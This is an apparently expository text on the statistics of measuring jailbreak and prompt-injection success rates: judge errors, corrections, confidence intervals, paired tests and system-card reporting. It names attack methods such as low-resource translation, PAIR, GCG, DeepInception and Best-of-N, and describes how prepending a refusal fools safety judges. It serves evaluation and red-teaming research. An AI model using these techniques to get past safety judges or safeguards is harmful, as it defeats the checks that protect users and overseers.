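| GPT-4 with an earlier harmfulness scale | +0.208 | 0.262 | 0.157 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.161 | 0.197 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT scoring guide | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.846 |

The phrase list tended to rank the attacks in the wrong order. Other figures in the paper imply that people gave about three quarters of the responses the lowest possible score, and that the phrase list counted nearly two thirds of those as successes. Because harmless responses are so common, they also make the scoring guide look more accurate than it is on the other responses. Its average distance from the human score was 0.077 across all responses, but 0.196 on those that people rated above zero.

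Souly and colleagues attribute the phrase list's errors to the attacks often making the model less capable. They applied 37 attacks to Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse harmful requests. The attacks that were best at preventing refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse and to lower GPT-4o's scores on ordinary exam questions. An attack can therefore stop a model from refusing without giving the attacker a useful answer.

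### Eight attacks, three judges

The choice of judge can move an attack from first place to last. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen3, all small open models, with 50 harmful requests. They used three judges:

- a phrase list
- the classifier from the Generation Exploitation paper, which learned from people's preferences between pairs of responses
- a larger Qwen3 model with the StrongREJECT guide, which counted scores above 0.5 as successes.

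The table gives the average over the three models, so each figure is a share of 150 cases.

| Attack | Phrase list | Classifier | Scoring guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR (a second model revises the request) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting (the target model revises it) | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception (a fictional scenario) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
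| GCG (a search for text to add) | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN (a genetic search for a prompt) | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Harmful examples before the request | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

The researchers translated each request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, low-resource languages with little text for training models, and translated the responses back into English. This attack succeeded in 144 of 150 cases by the phrase list and in 4 by the scoring guide. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 Vicuna responses that a scoring model had selected for the classifier and found that 31 merely translated the request. For instance, when asked for a letter falsely accusing someone, Vicuna returned a garbled version of the request. The classifier counted 40 of the 50 as successes, so it must have accepted at least 21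 of these translations.

The phrase list doesn't always give the highest success rate. For persuasion on Vicuna, 46 of the 50 requests were successes by the phrase list and all 50 were by the scoring guide. So for at least four requests, every response contained a refusal phrase, but at least one response still qualified as a success under the scoring guide.

A disagreement between judges doesn't show which of them is wrong. The classifier counted no successes for DeepInception, while the scoring guide counted 56 in 150 cases. The classifier may have missed successes because of the fictional setting, or the scoring guide may have been too lenient. Nguyen and colleagues had no human reference labels for individual responses, so they couldn't count either judge's errors. The model used with the scoring guide also wrote the persuasion prompts and guided PAIR's search, so it was not an independent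 judge of those two attacks.

The attacks also had different numbers of tries, and changing these numbers reversed a ranking. On Vicuna, under the scoring guide, DeepInception succeeded on 32% of requests with one response each, while rewriting succeeded on 64% with five separate searches of up to five rounds each. When Nguyen and colleagues gave DeepInception five responses per request and limited rewriting to one search of up to five rounds, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%.

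For rewriting, this second comparison changed both the number of responses and the number of starting points for the search, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Repeated independent searches could roughly explain the figures. If a single search has a 16% chance of success on every request, at least one of five independent searches succeeds with probability 1 − 0.84^5, or 58%, which is not far from 64%.

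The judging methods also gave different results when Llama 2 answered each unaltered request 100 times. The share of requests with at least one response judged successful was 100% by the phrase list, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the scoring guide. Some responses were incoherent text that contained words from the request, which a phrase list counts as successful. The scoring guide's result was closest to the 42% the researchers found in an informal reading, but they had no written criteria for that reading.

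Nguyen and colleagues ran the experiments once and don't claim that the differences are statistically significant. The gap between 96.0% and 2.7% is far too large to be chance, but attacks with similar rates could easily rank differently in another run.

### How errors change the measured rate

A judge can make two kinds of error, and the measured attack success rate depends on both. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it counts as successes.

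Let α be the true success rate. Out of N responses, αN are real successes, of which the judge counts TPR × αN. The other (1 − α)N are failures, of which it wrongly counts FPR × (1 − α)N. Adding the two and dividing by N gives the rate we should expect to measure:

expected measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that two equally vulnerable systems can appear to differ. In their example, the true attack success rate is 0.5 for both systems, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of each system's responses.

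| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy of the judge | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected measured rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The attack really succeeds in 50 of each system's 100 responses. For system A, the judge counts 38 of the successes and 8 of the failures as successes, a total of 46. For system B, it counts 45 and 15, a total of 60. System B looks 14 points more vulnerable only because the judge makes different errors on its responses. Reporting the judge's accuracy would not reveal this, since it is 80% for both systems.

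Something similar happens with real models. Chouldechova and colleagues mention that judges often mistook Claude 2.1's particular way of responding safely for compliance, but rarely made such errors with other models. They also cite an attack whose success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% according to a ChatGPT judge. Which model appears safer therefore depends on the judge.

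A judge's error rate can also differ between attacks. Attacks that add meaningless strings of characters may cause the model to produce more odd responses, some of which the judge mistakes for harmful ones. Such an attack would have a higher measured success rate than an equally effective one written in plain language.

### Correcting a measured rate

If we know the judge's error rates, we can solve the formula for the true rate:

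α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.5 for system B and (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.5 for system A. Statisticians call the formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using it for language-model judges and estimating the two error rates from responses that people have also labelled.

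The correction requires a judge that can tell successes from failures. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) states that the denominator, TPR − FPR, must not be zero. If TPR equals FPR, the judge labels the same share of successful and failed attacks as successes, so its verdicts contain no information about the true rate. The closer TPR and FPR are, the more the correction magnifies any error in the measured rate. An error of 3 percentage points becomes 5 points when the difference is 0.6 and 30 points when it is 0.1.

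The correction can also produce an impossible rate. If the measured rate for system B happened to be 25% in a small sample, the corrected rate would be −8%. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents stay within the limits of their task, restricts the corrected rate to between 0 and 1. It reports corrected rates only as a sensitivity analysis, alongside the judge's uncorrected results and the violations that a program verified.

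Human labels are expensive, but reusing a judge's error rates from one system to correct another system's results can give the wrong answer. In the example above, correcting system A with system B's error rates gives (0.46 − 0.30)/0.60, or 27% instead of 50%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such an error in real data on whether two language models answered biology exam questions correctly. With shared error rates, the correction put the less accurate model ahead, and the confidence interval made this wrong ranking look well established.

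Fiedler suggests reporting TPR minus FPR for each model and checking whether it differs between them, but he cautions that a small difference isn't enough to justify sharing the error rates. In the example, TPR minus FPR is exactly 0.60 for both systems, yet correcting with shared error rates gives a result that is wrong by 23 points. Comparing TPR and FPR separately is safer.

A developer who only needs to know whether the true rate is below some limit can convert the limit instead of the measurement, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does for failure rates in general. With system B's judge, a limit of 5% on the true rate becomes a limit of 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.05, or 33%, on the measured rate. A measured rate of 20% would look alarming but would be well below the converted limit.

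### What human labels have shown about judges

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with the majority verdict of three people on 596 responses from HarmBench. One judge was the HarmBench classifier, and the other three were small general models with a short scoring guide. The paper reports precision, the share of a judge's successes that are real, and recall, or TPR. We can calculate the other columns below from these. The majority verdict was that about 270 of the responses were harmful, a success rate of 45%.

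| Judge | TPR | FPR | Measured success rate | TPR − FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% | 53% | 0.81 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 13% | 36% | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 1% | 8% | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 1% | 3% | 0.05 |

The measured success rate for the same 596 responses ranges from 3% to 53%, depending on the judge. The correction formula is reasonable to use with the first two judges, but with the smallest model it would multiply any error in the measured rate by nearly 20.

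Gao proposes a simpler correction, multiplying the measured rate by the judge's precision. This works well for the classifier, giving 44%. For Qwen2.5-7B it gives 8% again because, as Gao acknowledges, precision doesn't account for successes the judge missed. Precision also depends on how often the attack succeeds. A judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% has a precision of 90% if half of the responses are real successes, but only 32% if 5% are. Researchers therefore shouldn't reuse a precision figure from one attack for another.

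Gao also put a sentence of refusal in front of responses that the judges had correctly counted as harmful, and left the rest unchanged. This reversed between 39% and 88% of the general models' verdicts but only 0.4% of the classifier's. A different method, searching for text that exploits the classifier's internal parameters, reversed 21 of 30 verdicts.

Gao recommends trained classifiers over general models on this evidence, but his experiment doesn't support so broad a recommendation. The general models were small, he didn't tune their instructions, and he tested the HarmBench classifier on the dataset built to validate it. Souly and colleagues found that a stronger general model with a detailed guide did slightly better than the same classifier.

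The HarmBench classifier did much worse in a larger study by Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They collected human labels for 6,642 responses to five kinds of attack on four models. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four judges were right slightly more than half the time on average. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy on responses to plain, repeated requests was 45% for one model and 58% for another, compared with 90% in Gao's study.

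The selection of responses probably explains much of this gap. Schwinn and colleagues had people label only responses that a trained version of the StrongREJECT judge had already counted as harmful, since nearly all the rest were obvious failures. This left the difficult cases. If 90% of all responses are plain refusals that a judge always recognises, and it classifies 57% of the others correctly, its overall accuracy is about 96%. High agreement in earlier studies is therefore compatible with near-random results in this one, and "coin flip" describes the judges' performance only on doubtful responses.

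Doubtful responses matter most for the success rate, however, because most false successes come from them. People agreed with the StrongREJECT judge on only 1,437 (22%) of the 6,642 responses it counted as harmful. (The paper prints 78% beside 1,437, apparently because two percentages were swapped.) Even a good judge can have precision this low. If only 1% of responses are really harmful, a judge that catches every one of them and has an FPR of 3.5% will have a precision of about 22%.

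Using several judges together helped only to a limited extent. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong. When all the other judges were wrong about a response, the remaining one was right as little as 17% of the time. Independent judges would not show such a drop in accuracy, so these judges' errors must have common causes. The researchers therefore propose a smaller benchmark of 41 requests on which judges are more reliable, with an average accuracy of 70%. The smaller benchmark makes the measurement more accurate but leaves out the kinds of harm that are hardest to recognise.

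Agreement seems to be higher when success has a visible effect. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) studies attacks on AI agents, where a person can check the record of an agent's actions to see whether it did what the attacker wanted. Human reviewers agreed with one judge on 94% of a sample and with another on 98%. All the errors were among the supposed successes, which made up half of each sample, so 12% and 4% of the supposed successes were false.

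Comparing how many responses people and a judge rate as unsafe doesn't show whether the judge is reliable, because its errors can cancel out. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), people rated 136 of 300 responses in ten languages as unsafe, and GPT-4o rated 150 as unsafe. The totals would be just as close if GPT-4o had wrongly flagged 64 responses and missed 50 others. In Swahili, GPT-4o rated 94 of 311 responses as invalid, neither safe nor unsafe. The unsafe share is 41% if these are kept in the denominator and 59% if they are dropped.

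*MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-message attacks, shows that a low false positive rate (FPR) isn't enough to make a judge reliable. Of its two main judges, the GPT-based one had a much lower FPR but agreed with people less often. Two newer judges gave success rates about 30% apart for the same two models. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) lists false positives and false negatives separately for each judge it compares with human labels, which is better practice.

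Human labels contain errors too. In Gao's study, two people checked 80 responses whose verdicts had been reversed, and disagreed about five. In two of those cases, the opening refusal had misled one person, as it had the judges. People may also apply different standards. Schwinn and colleagues told their raters to count a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work, whereas StrongREJECT gives higher scores for useful detail. As *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out, if researchers treat imperfect human labels as the truth, the TPR and FPR measure agreement with the raters, and any correction based on them will reproduce the raters' mistakes.

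### A hundred chances to be wrong

Even a small FPR becomes a serious problem when one success in many tries is enough. Suppose an attack never works, and the judge wrongly counts 2% of failed responses as successes. If its errors are independent, the probability that it counts at least one of K responses is

1 − (1 − FPR)^K

If a judge wrongly marks 2% of failed attempts as successes, and its errors are independent, an attack that never succeeds will have an expected measured success rate of 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, with K = 100 attempts. This is the any-of-K formula with the judge's error rate in place of the attacker's success rate per attempt.

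The same errors make useless and effective attacks hard to tell apart. The table compares the useless attack with one that actually succeeds on 1% of tries at each request. A judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2% scores both attacks.

| | Useless attack | Effective attack |
|---|---|---|
| True rate, 1 try | 0% | 1% |
| Measured rate, 1 try | 2% | 2.9% |
| True rate, 100 tries | 0% | 63% |
| Measured rate, 100 tries | 87% | 95% |

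After 100 tries, a real difference of 63 percentage points appears as a difference of 8. The correction formula helps little here because it needs the error rates for whole requests instead of single responses. The false positive rate per request is 87%, so the true positive rate can be at most 13 points higher, and the correction would multiply any error in the measured rate by at least 7.5.

Independent errors are the worst case for a given FPR. If the judge wrongly counts every response to 2% of the requests as a success and makes no mistakes on the others, the measured rate stays at 2% however many tries there are. Real judges probably fall between these two cases, so researchers have to check the result for whole requests as well as the FPR for single responses.

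Schwinn and colleagues found signs of this problem in Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 small random variations of a request. In their main example, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks they compared, but the lowest once they corrected for the judge's precision. They recommend collecting several apparent successes for each request instead of stopping at the first. With an FPR of 2% and 100 independent tries, requiring five apparent successes would reduce the useless attack's rate from 87% to about 5%. It would also miss many requests on which an attack really works only once or twice in 100 tries.

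When there are few requests, people can check the apparent successes by hand. For 50 requests with 100 responses each, a judge with an FPR of 2% produces at most about 100 false successes. A person can read only the responses that the judge counted as successes and stop at the first real one for each request, which is far less reading than all 5,000 responses. This check does not find the successes that the judge missed, so the result is a lower limit on the true any-of-100 rate.

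## How much of a difference is chance?

When Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks on the model Vicuna, rewriting succeeded on 32 of 50 requests and DeepInception on 16. A different set of 50 requests would have given different counts, and a second run on the same 50 might have too. A confidence interval expresses this variation as a range of true success rates that are consistent with the result.

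### An interval for one success rate

The simplest 95% interval is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It works badly for small samples and for rates near 0 or 1. If none of 50 attacks succeeds, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if 50 failures proved that the attack can never work. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small benchmarks with known true rates. With 100 questions, the simple 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which for n cases and a measured rate p is

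centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 32 successes in 50, p is 0.64 and z²/n is 0.0768. The centre is (0.64 + 0.0384)/1.0768, or 63.0%, and the half-width is 1.820 × √(0.004608 + 0.000384), or 12.9 points.

| Successes in 50 | Rate | Simple interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64% | 50.7–77.3% | 50.1–75.9% |
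| 16 | 32% | 19.1–44.9% | 20.8–45.8% |
| 0 | 0% | 0–0% | 0–7.1% |

If researchers repeated an experiment many times with new requests and calculated a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true success rate. With 50 requests, each interval is about 25 percentage points wide, so a difference of a few points between two attacks is weak evidence that one works better.

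*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide from the AI company Anthropic, recommends the simple interval. This conflicts less with the other recommendation than it seems to, because Miller has larger tests in mind and suggests that new ones contain at least 1,000 questions. At that size, the two formulas give nearly the same interval unless the rate is close to 0 or 1. Jailbreak tests often use far fewer requests, and the Wilson interval is hardly more work to calculate.

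### When no attack succeeds

If the true success rate is p, the chance that n independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)^n. The largest p for which this chance is still at least 5% gives a one-sided upper bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With no successes in 50, as when Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each unaltered request once, the bound is 5.8%. Statisticians often approximate it by 3/n, the "rule of three", which gives 6%. (The Wilson interval's 7.1% is higher because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% on each side.)

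Detecting rare failures requires much larger tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model failing on one request in 1,000 has a 73% chance of passing all 313 requests of the StrongREJECT benchmark. A tester needs about 3,000 requests to bring that chance below 5%. Publishing the upper bound requires no extra testing and gives readers more information than "0%" alone. For instance, if a model gives no harmful responses to 520 requests, the upper bound is 0.57%.

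### The number of counted inputs

For the conditional success rate, n in these formulas is the number of clean inputs that the model classified correctly, not the size of the test set, so it differs between models. In the earlier example, model A classified 800 of the 1,000 clean images correctly and model B 600. The attack success rates were 75% against model A (Wilson interval 71.9–77.9%) and 70% against model B (66.2–73.5%). Model B's interval is wider mainly because its n is smaller.

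The effect is stronger in small tests. With 50 images, the same clean accuracies leave 40 images to count for model A and 30 for model B. If an attack never succeeds on either model, the upper bound on its success rate is 7.2% for A and 9.5% for B, although both papers would report 0%. To count 800 images for a model with 60% clean accuracy, a researcher has to start with about 1,330.

### Two attacks on the same requests

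Suppose attack A succeeds on 30 of 50 requests and attack B on 22 of the same 50. The Wilson intervals, 46–72% and 31–58%, overlap widely. The attacks may still be distinguishable, because comparing the intervals ignores which requests each attack succeeded on. The table shows two ways the same rates could arise.

| | Similar successes | Unrelated successes |
|---|---|---|
| Both attacks succeed | 20 | 13 |
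| Only A succeeds | 10 | 17 |
| Only B succeeds | 2 | 9 |
| Neither succeeds | 18 | 11 |
| Difference in success rate | 16 points | 16 points |
| 95% interval for the difference | 3.2 to 28.8 | −3.5 to 35.5 |
| McNemar test, p-value | 0.04 | 0.17 |

McNemar's test uses only the requests on which one attack succeeds and the other fails, because the rest don't help to decide which attack is better. If the attacks were equally good, each of these requests would be like a coin toss between A and B. The left-hand column has 12 such requests, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 is 2 × 79/4,096, or about 4%. In the right-hand column, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 9 would happen by chance about 17% of the time.

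With b requests on which only A succeeds and c on which only B does, the standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

This is 6.5 points in the left column and 9.9 in the right. A calculation that ignored the pairing would give 9.9 points in both. Pairing helps when the two attacks tend to succeed on the same requests, which is likely if some requests are easier than others. Miller calls the gain in precision "free" because it needs no extra data. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of how much a guardrail contributes to a model's refusals, uses Wilson intervals for single rates and McNemar tests for changes on the same 100 prompts.

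Nguyen and colleagues published only the totals for rewriting and DeepInception, but these are enough to bound the p-value. If all 16 of DeepInception's successes were among rewriting's 32, then rewriting alone succeeded on 16 requests and DeepInception alone on none, which gives a p-value of about 0.00003. If the attacks never succeeded on the same request, the counts are 32 and 16, and p is about 0.03. Chance is a poor explanation for the gap in either case. But rewriting had many more tries, so the gap doesn't show that it is the better attack.

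Comparing many pairs of attacks makes false alarms likely. Eight attacks form 28 pairs, so even if all eight were equally good, we'd expect one or two pairs to differ "significantly" at the 5% level. The strictest common remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of pairs, which lowers it here to about 0.18%. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a public ranking of nine language models by accuracy. After a correction for the 36 possible pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were no longer significant.

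### A hundred responses to one request

One hundred responses to each of 50 requests are not 5,000 independent cases. If a model always answers a particular request, its hundredth answer adds no information beyond the first.

Let each request have its own probability p that a response succeeds. With n requests and K responses to each, the standard error of the average success rate is

√((variance of p between requests + average of p(1 − p) / K) / n)

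Collecting more responses shrinks only the second term. The two sets of requests from the earlier discussion of repeated tries, which both have an average p of 0.2, show the extremes.

| Requests | Standard error if all 5,000 responses count as independent | Correct standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All have p = 0.2 | 0.6 points | 0.6 points |
| A fifth have p = 1, the rest have p = 0 | 0.6 points | 5.7 points |

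In the bottom row, the pooled calculation makes the interval ten times too narrow. The easiest fix is to reduce each request to one number, such as its share of successful responses or its any-of-K result, and then calculate the standard error over the 50 requests.

The same problem arises when a test contains several versions of one request. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a benchmark of the filters that guard language models, uses 6,406 jailbreak prompts built from 720 base requests. If a filter's success depends mostly on the base request, the effective number of cases is closer to 720. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which widen the interval according to how strongly results within a group agree. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, clustered standard errors were three times as large as ordinary ones.

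Clustering also affects paired tests. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026) points out that McNemar's test assumes independent pairs, but its own data repeat 24 tasks three times, and the tasks share eight templates. As a check, it adds up the differences for each task and counts how often randomly reversing the signs of these totals would give a result as large as the observed one. Corrections for clustering can also fail when there are few groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow when samples were small, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage.

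More responses per request are still useful, but how useful depends on what is being estimated. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes performance on a benchmark's fixed questions from performance on the broader population of similar questions. In the bottom row of the table, we know that the success rate on these 50 requests is exactly 20%, and the standard error of 5.7 points applies to the estimated rate for the broader population of similar requests. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the broader population. A claim that a model is vulnerable to an attack is usually about the broader population, so it needs the wider interval.

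Repeating each question also helps when results vary a lot from one response to the next. In Miller's example with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest difference that a test can reliably detect from about 13 points to about 7.5.

### Changing the seed

Computer programs make random choices from a starting number, the seed. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) changed a seed that affected only the order in which a benchmark listed tools, which should have had no influence on security. In each of the benchmark's 400 cases, an AI agent has a few ordinary tools and one planted by an attacker, and the attack succeeds if the agent calls the planted tool.

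For one agent, 59 of the 400 verdicts differed between two seeds. Across seven agents, changing the seed altered up to 17% of an agent's verdicts but never moved its success rate by more than 5 percentage points, because changes from success to failure largely cancelled changes from failure to success. If each of 59 changes were equally likely to go either way, the success rate would typically move by √59/400, or 1.9 points. That is enough to matter when effects are small, as with one defence that appeared to lower the success rate by 4.5 points with one seed and by 1.8 with another.

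Fixing the seed makes a run repeatable, but it also hides this variation, because every rerun repeats the same chance outcomes. Bounite and Iklassov instead averaged each side of a comparison over six random tool orders. In simulations with a built-in defence effect of 3 points, this averaging detected the effect in all 2,000 trials, while a McNemar test on single runs detected it in 29.5%.

Sorting the tools by name can also bias the success rate. For some agents, it gave a rate up to 19 points higher than sorting in reverse, because the benchmark's naming convention put the attacker's tools first. Repeated runs with the same sorting rule would not reveal this difference.

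### Ten verdicts out of ten

The judge's verdicts can also be random. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) studied randomness in both attacks and verdicts, using four jailbreak attacks, five target models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, two sizes of the judge model Llama Guard, and five seeds. They counted a jailbreak as successful only if the judge found the response harmful every time, and compared the results for one verdict and for ten.

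Requiring the judge to return a verdict of "harmful" ten times out of ten lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations tested. For the attack PAIR, the rate fell from 96% to 80%. Setting the judge's temperature to 0, so that it gave the same verdict each time, eliminated the decline.

This last result suggests that the judge assessed the same response ten times. If each verdict had been on a new response from the target model, some decline should have remained, because the model's responses vary too. The experiment is good evidence that a judge can give different verdicts on the same response, but it doesn't show how reliably a jailbreak works when an attacker uses it again.

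Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that rates based on a single verdict are biased upward. The decline doesn't prove this, because all-of-K success is a different estimand. If the judge calls a response harmful with probability q each time, independently, then

chance of one harmful verdict = q

chance of K harmful verdicts out of K = q^K

If the judge calls a response harmful with probability q = 0.9, ten out of ten verdicts will be harmful only 35% of the time. The all-of-K rate must fall as K grows unless every q is 0 or 1, so it would fall even if the single-verdict rate were exactly right. Suppose half of all responses are really harmful, and the judge calls a harmful response harmful 90% of the time and a harmless one harmful 10% of the time. The expected single-verdict rate is 50%, which is correct, but the ten-of-ten rate is about 17%. A majority vote would reduce the noise without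 this distortion. With q = 0.9, at least six of ten verdicts are harmful 99.8% of the time.

All-of-K success is a reasonable measure for someone who wants to count only the clearest cases. If it is computed over K new responses instead of K verdicts on the same response, it also suits an attacker who needs a prompt to work every time. But it can't be treated as the true success rate, with the single-verdict rate as a faulty estimate of it.

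The paper is also inconsistent about the effect of the judge's temperature. According to its introduction, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 "inflates" the single-verdict rate by up to 54 points. According to the results section, there is a fall of 15 to 54 points, with the largest, from 86% to 32%, for the attack Crescendo with ten verdicts. The fall is more plausible arithmetically. If every response that passed at temperature 0 had a 91% chance of a harmful verdict at temperature 1, the ten-of-ten rate would drop from 86% to about 32%, but the single-verdict rate only to about 78%.

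Setting a judge's temperature to 0 makes its verdicts repeatable but does not make them correct. A judge that calls a borderline response harmful 60% of the time may call it harmful every time at temperature 0, even if it is not. Miller warns against lowering a model's temperature merely to reduce noise, since this can bias the result. A temperature of 0 also does not guarantee identical output from a commercial service. When Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each at temperature 0, the exact-match rate was 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

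The size of the experiment is unclear. The Wilson intervals in an appendix are based on 5,000 cases (1,000 prompts with five seeds each), but the comparison of seeds uses only ten prompts, so one changed verdict moves the rate by ten points. For a measured rate of 80%, the 95% Wilson interval is about 79% to 81% with 5,000 cases and 49% to 94% with ten.

| Cases assumed | 95% Wilson interval for a rate of 80% |
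|---|---|
| 5,000 | 79–81% |
| 50 (ten prompts, five seeds) | 67–89% |
| 10 (ten prompts) | 49–94% |

Even with 1,000 prompts, five runs on the same prompt would not be five independent cases. Using only ten prompts also exaggerates how much the seed would matter in a larger test. For most combinations, the rate varied by at most 20 points between seeds. If prompts vary independently, that 20-point spread would shrink to about 2 points with 1,000 prompts. Ten prompts also give little support to the advice that researchers need not report a seed when they only rank attacks.

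### Errors that a larger sample doesn't remove

A confidence interval doesn't account for a wrong denominator, an unequal number of tries or a biased judge. In the earlier example of system B, the true rate was 50%, but the judge's errors raised the expected measured rate to 60%. If the measured rate is exactly 60%, the intervals are as follows.

| Responses | 95% interval | Contains the true rate of 50%? |
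|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46–72% | yes |
| 5,000 | 59–61% | no |

The larger sample gives a precise estimate of the success rate measured by this judge, not of the true rate. The smaller sample's interval includes the true rate only because it is so wide. To correct the error, the researcher needs human labels for some of the responses rather than more responses.

Bounite and Iklassov describe a more extreme case, in which the server rejected every request and the benchmark recorded every attack as a failure, giving a success rate of 0%. For 400 such attacks, the formula for zero successes would give an upper bound of 0.7%, even though the model never processed any of them.

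## What must a report state for two rates to be compared?

A reader who didn't know that the model had processed none of the requests would mistake the broken server's 0% for perfect security. Other details, such as the number of attempts or the filters around the model, can change a rate almost as much. Language model developers publish many attack success rates in system cards, which describe their tests of a new model, but the cards vary in how many of these details they give.

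### Jailbreaks in a system card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two jailbreak tests of the model alone, without the classifiers and other safeguards that OpenAI adds in its products. Both tests report the defender's success rate, so the attack success rate is one minus the published figure.

The first test uses a fixed set of prompts about biological, violent and cyber risks, and OpenAI reports the share that the model refused, with 95% confidence intervals. In the second, an adaptive attacker converses with the model and changes its approach after each answer. The attacker gets n attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them, so one minus the pass rate is the any-of-n success rate. The figures from the two tests therefore aren't comparable.

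The fixed prompts favour newer models, which weakens comparisons between old and new. OpenAI instructed attacker models to write prompts that would get past earlier GPT models, and it warns that low refusal rates for those earlier models are therefore expected. Suppose 20% of all candidate prompts work on each of two models, independently. If a researcher keeps only the prompts that worked on the older model, the attack success rate is 100% for the older model and 20% for the newer one, although neither is safer.

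Training can distort the results of a fixed test too, because a model may learn to refuse the attacks it was trained on but remain vulnerable to others. OpenAI therefore took half of the test prompts from an attacker model that it had not used to produce training data. A report should give the rate on that half separately, because it better indicates how often new attacks would succeed.

### Attempts, settings and safeguards

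In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 breaks down the success of these attacks by type of task, number of attempts and safeguards. A later VentureBeat article gives figures for Claude Opus 4.8.

| Model and task | Attempts | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
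|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | 0% | – |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% | – |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 1 | 7.03% | 2.09% |

The attack success rate against one model can be 0%, 17.8%, 57.1% or 78.6%, depending on the task, the number of attempts and the safeguards. An average over tasks would depend on the mix of tasks, just as an average over images depends on the mix of classes.

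The rates for 200 attempts may also come from very few scenarios. The smallest number that could produce both rates is 14, with 11 successes for 78.6% and 8 for 57.1%. If there were only 14, the 95% Wilson intervals would be 52–92% and 33–79%, and a McNemar test of the safeguards' effect could not give a p-value below 0.25. Any multiple of 14 could give the same percentages with narrower intervals, so the counts would have to be published to show how precise the rates are.

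The difference between the two coding rows could mean that the newer model is much easier to attack, or that the attack changed. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic used an adaptive attacker built with a tool from the security firm Gray Swan. Telling the two explanations apart would require running the same attacker against both models.

Anthropic also tested browser agents in 129 web environments that it had kept out of training. VentureBeat gives a rate of 31% for Opus 4.8 before safeguards, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives 0% for Claude Opus 5 across 129 scenarios. The 0% is the same whether one counts attempts or scenarios, but the size of the improvement depends on whether the 31% is a share of attempts or of scenarios, and on whether both rates were measured with the same safeguards. If the 129 scenarios are a random sample of similar ones, zero successes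 is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3% per scenario.

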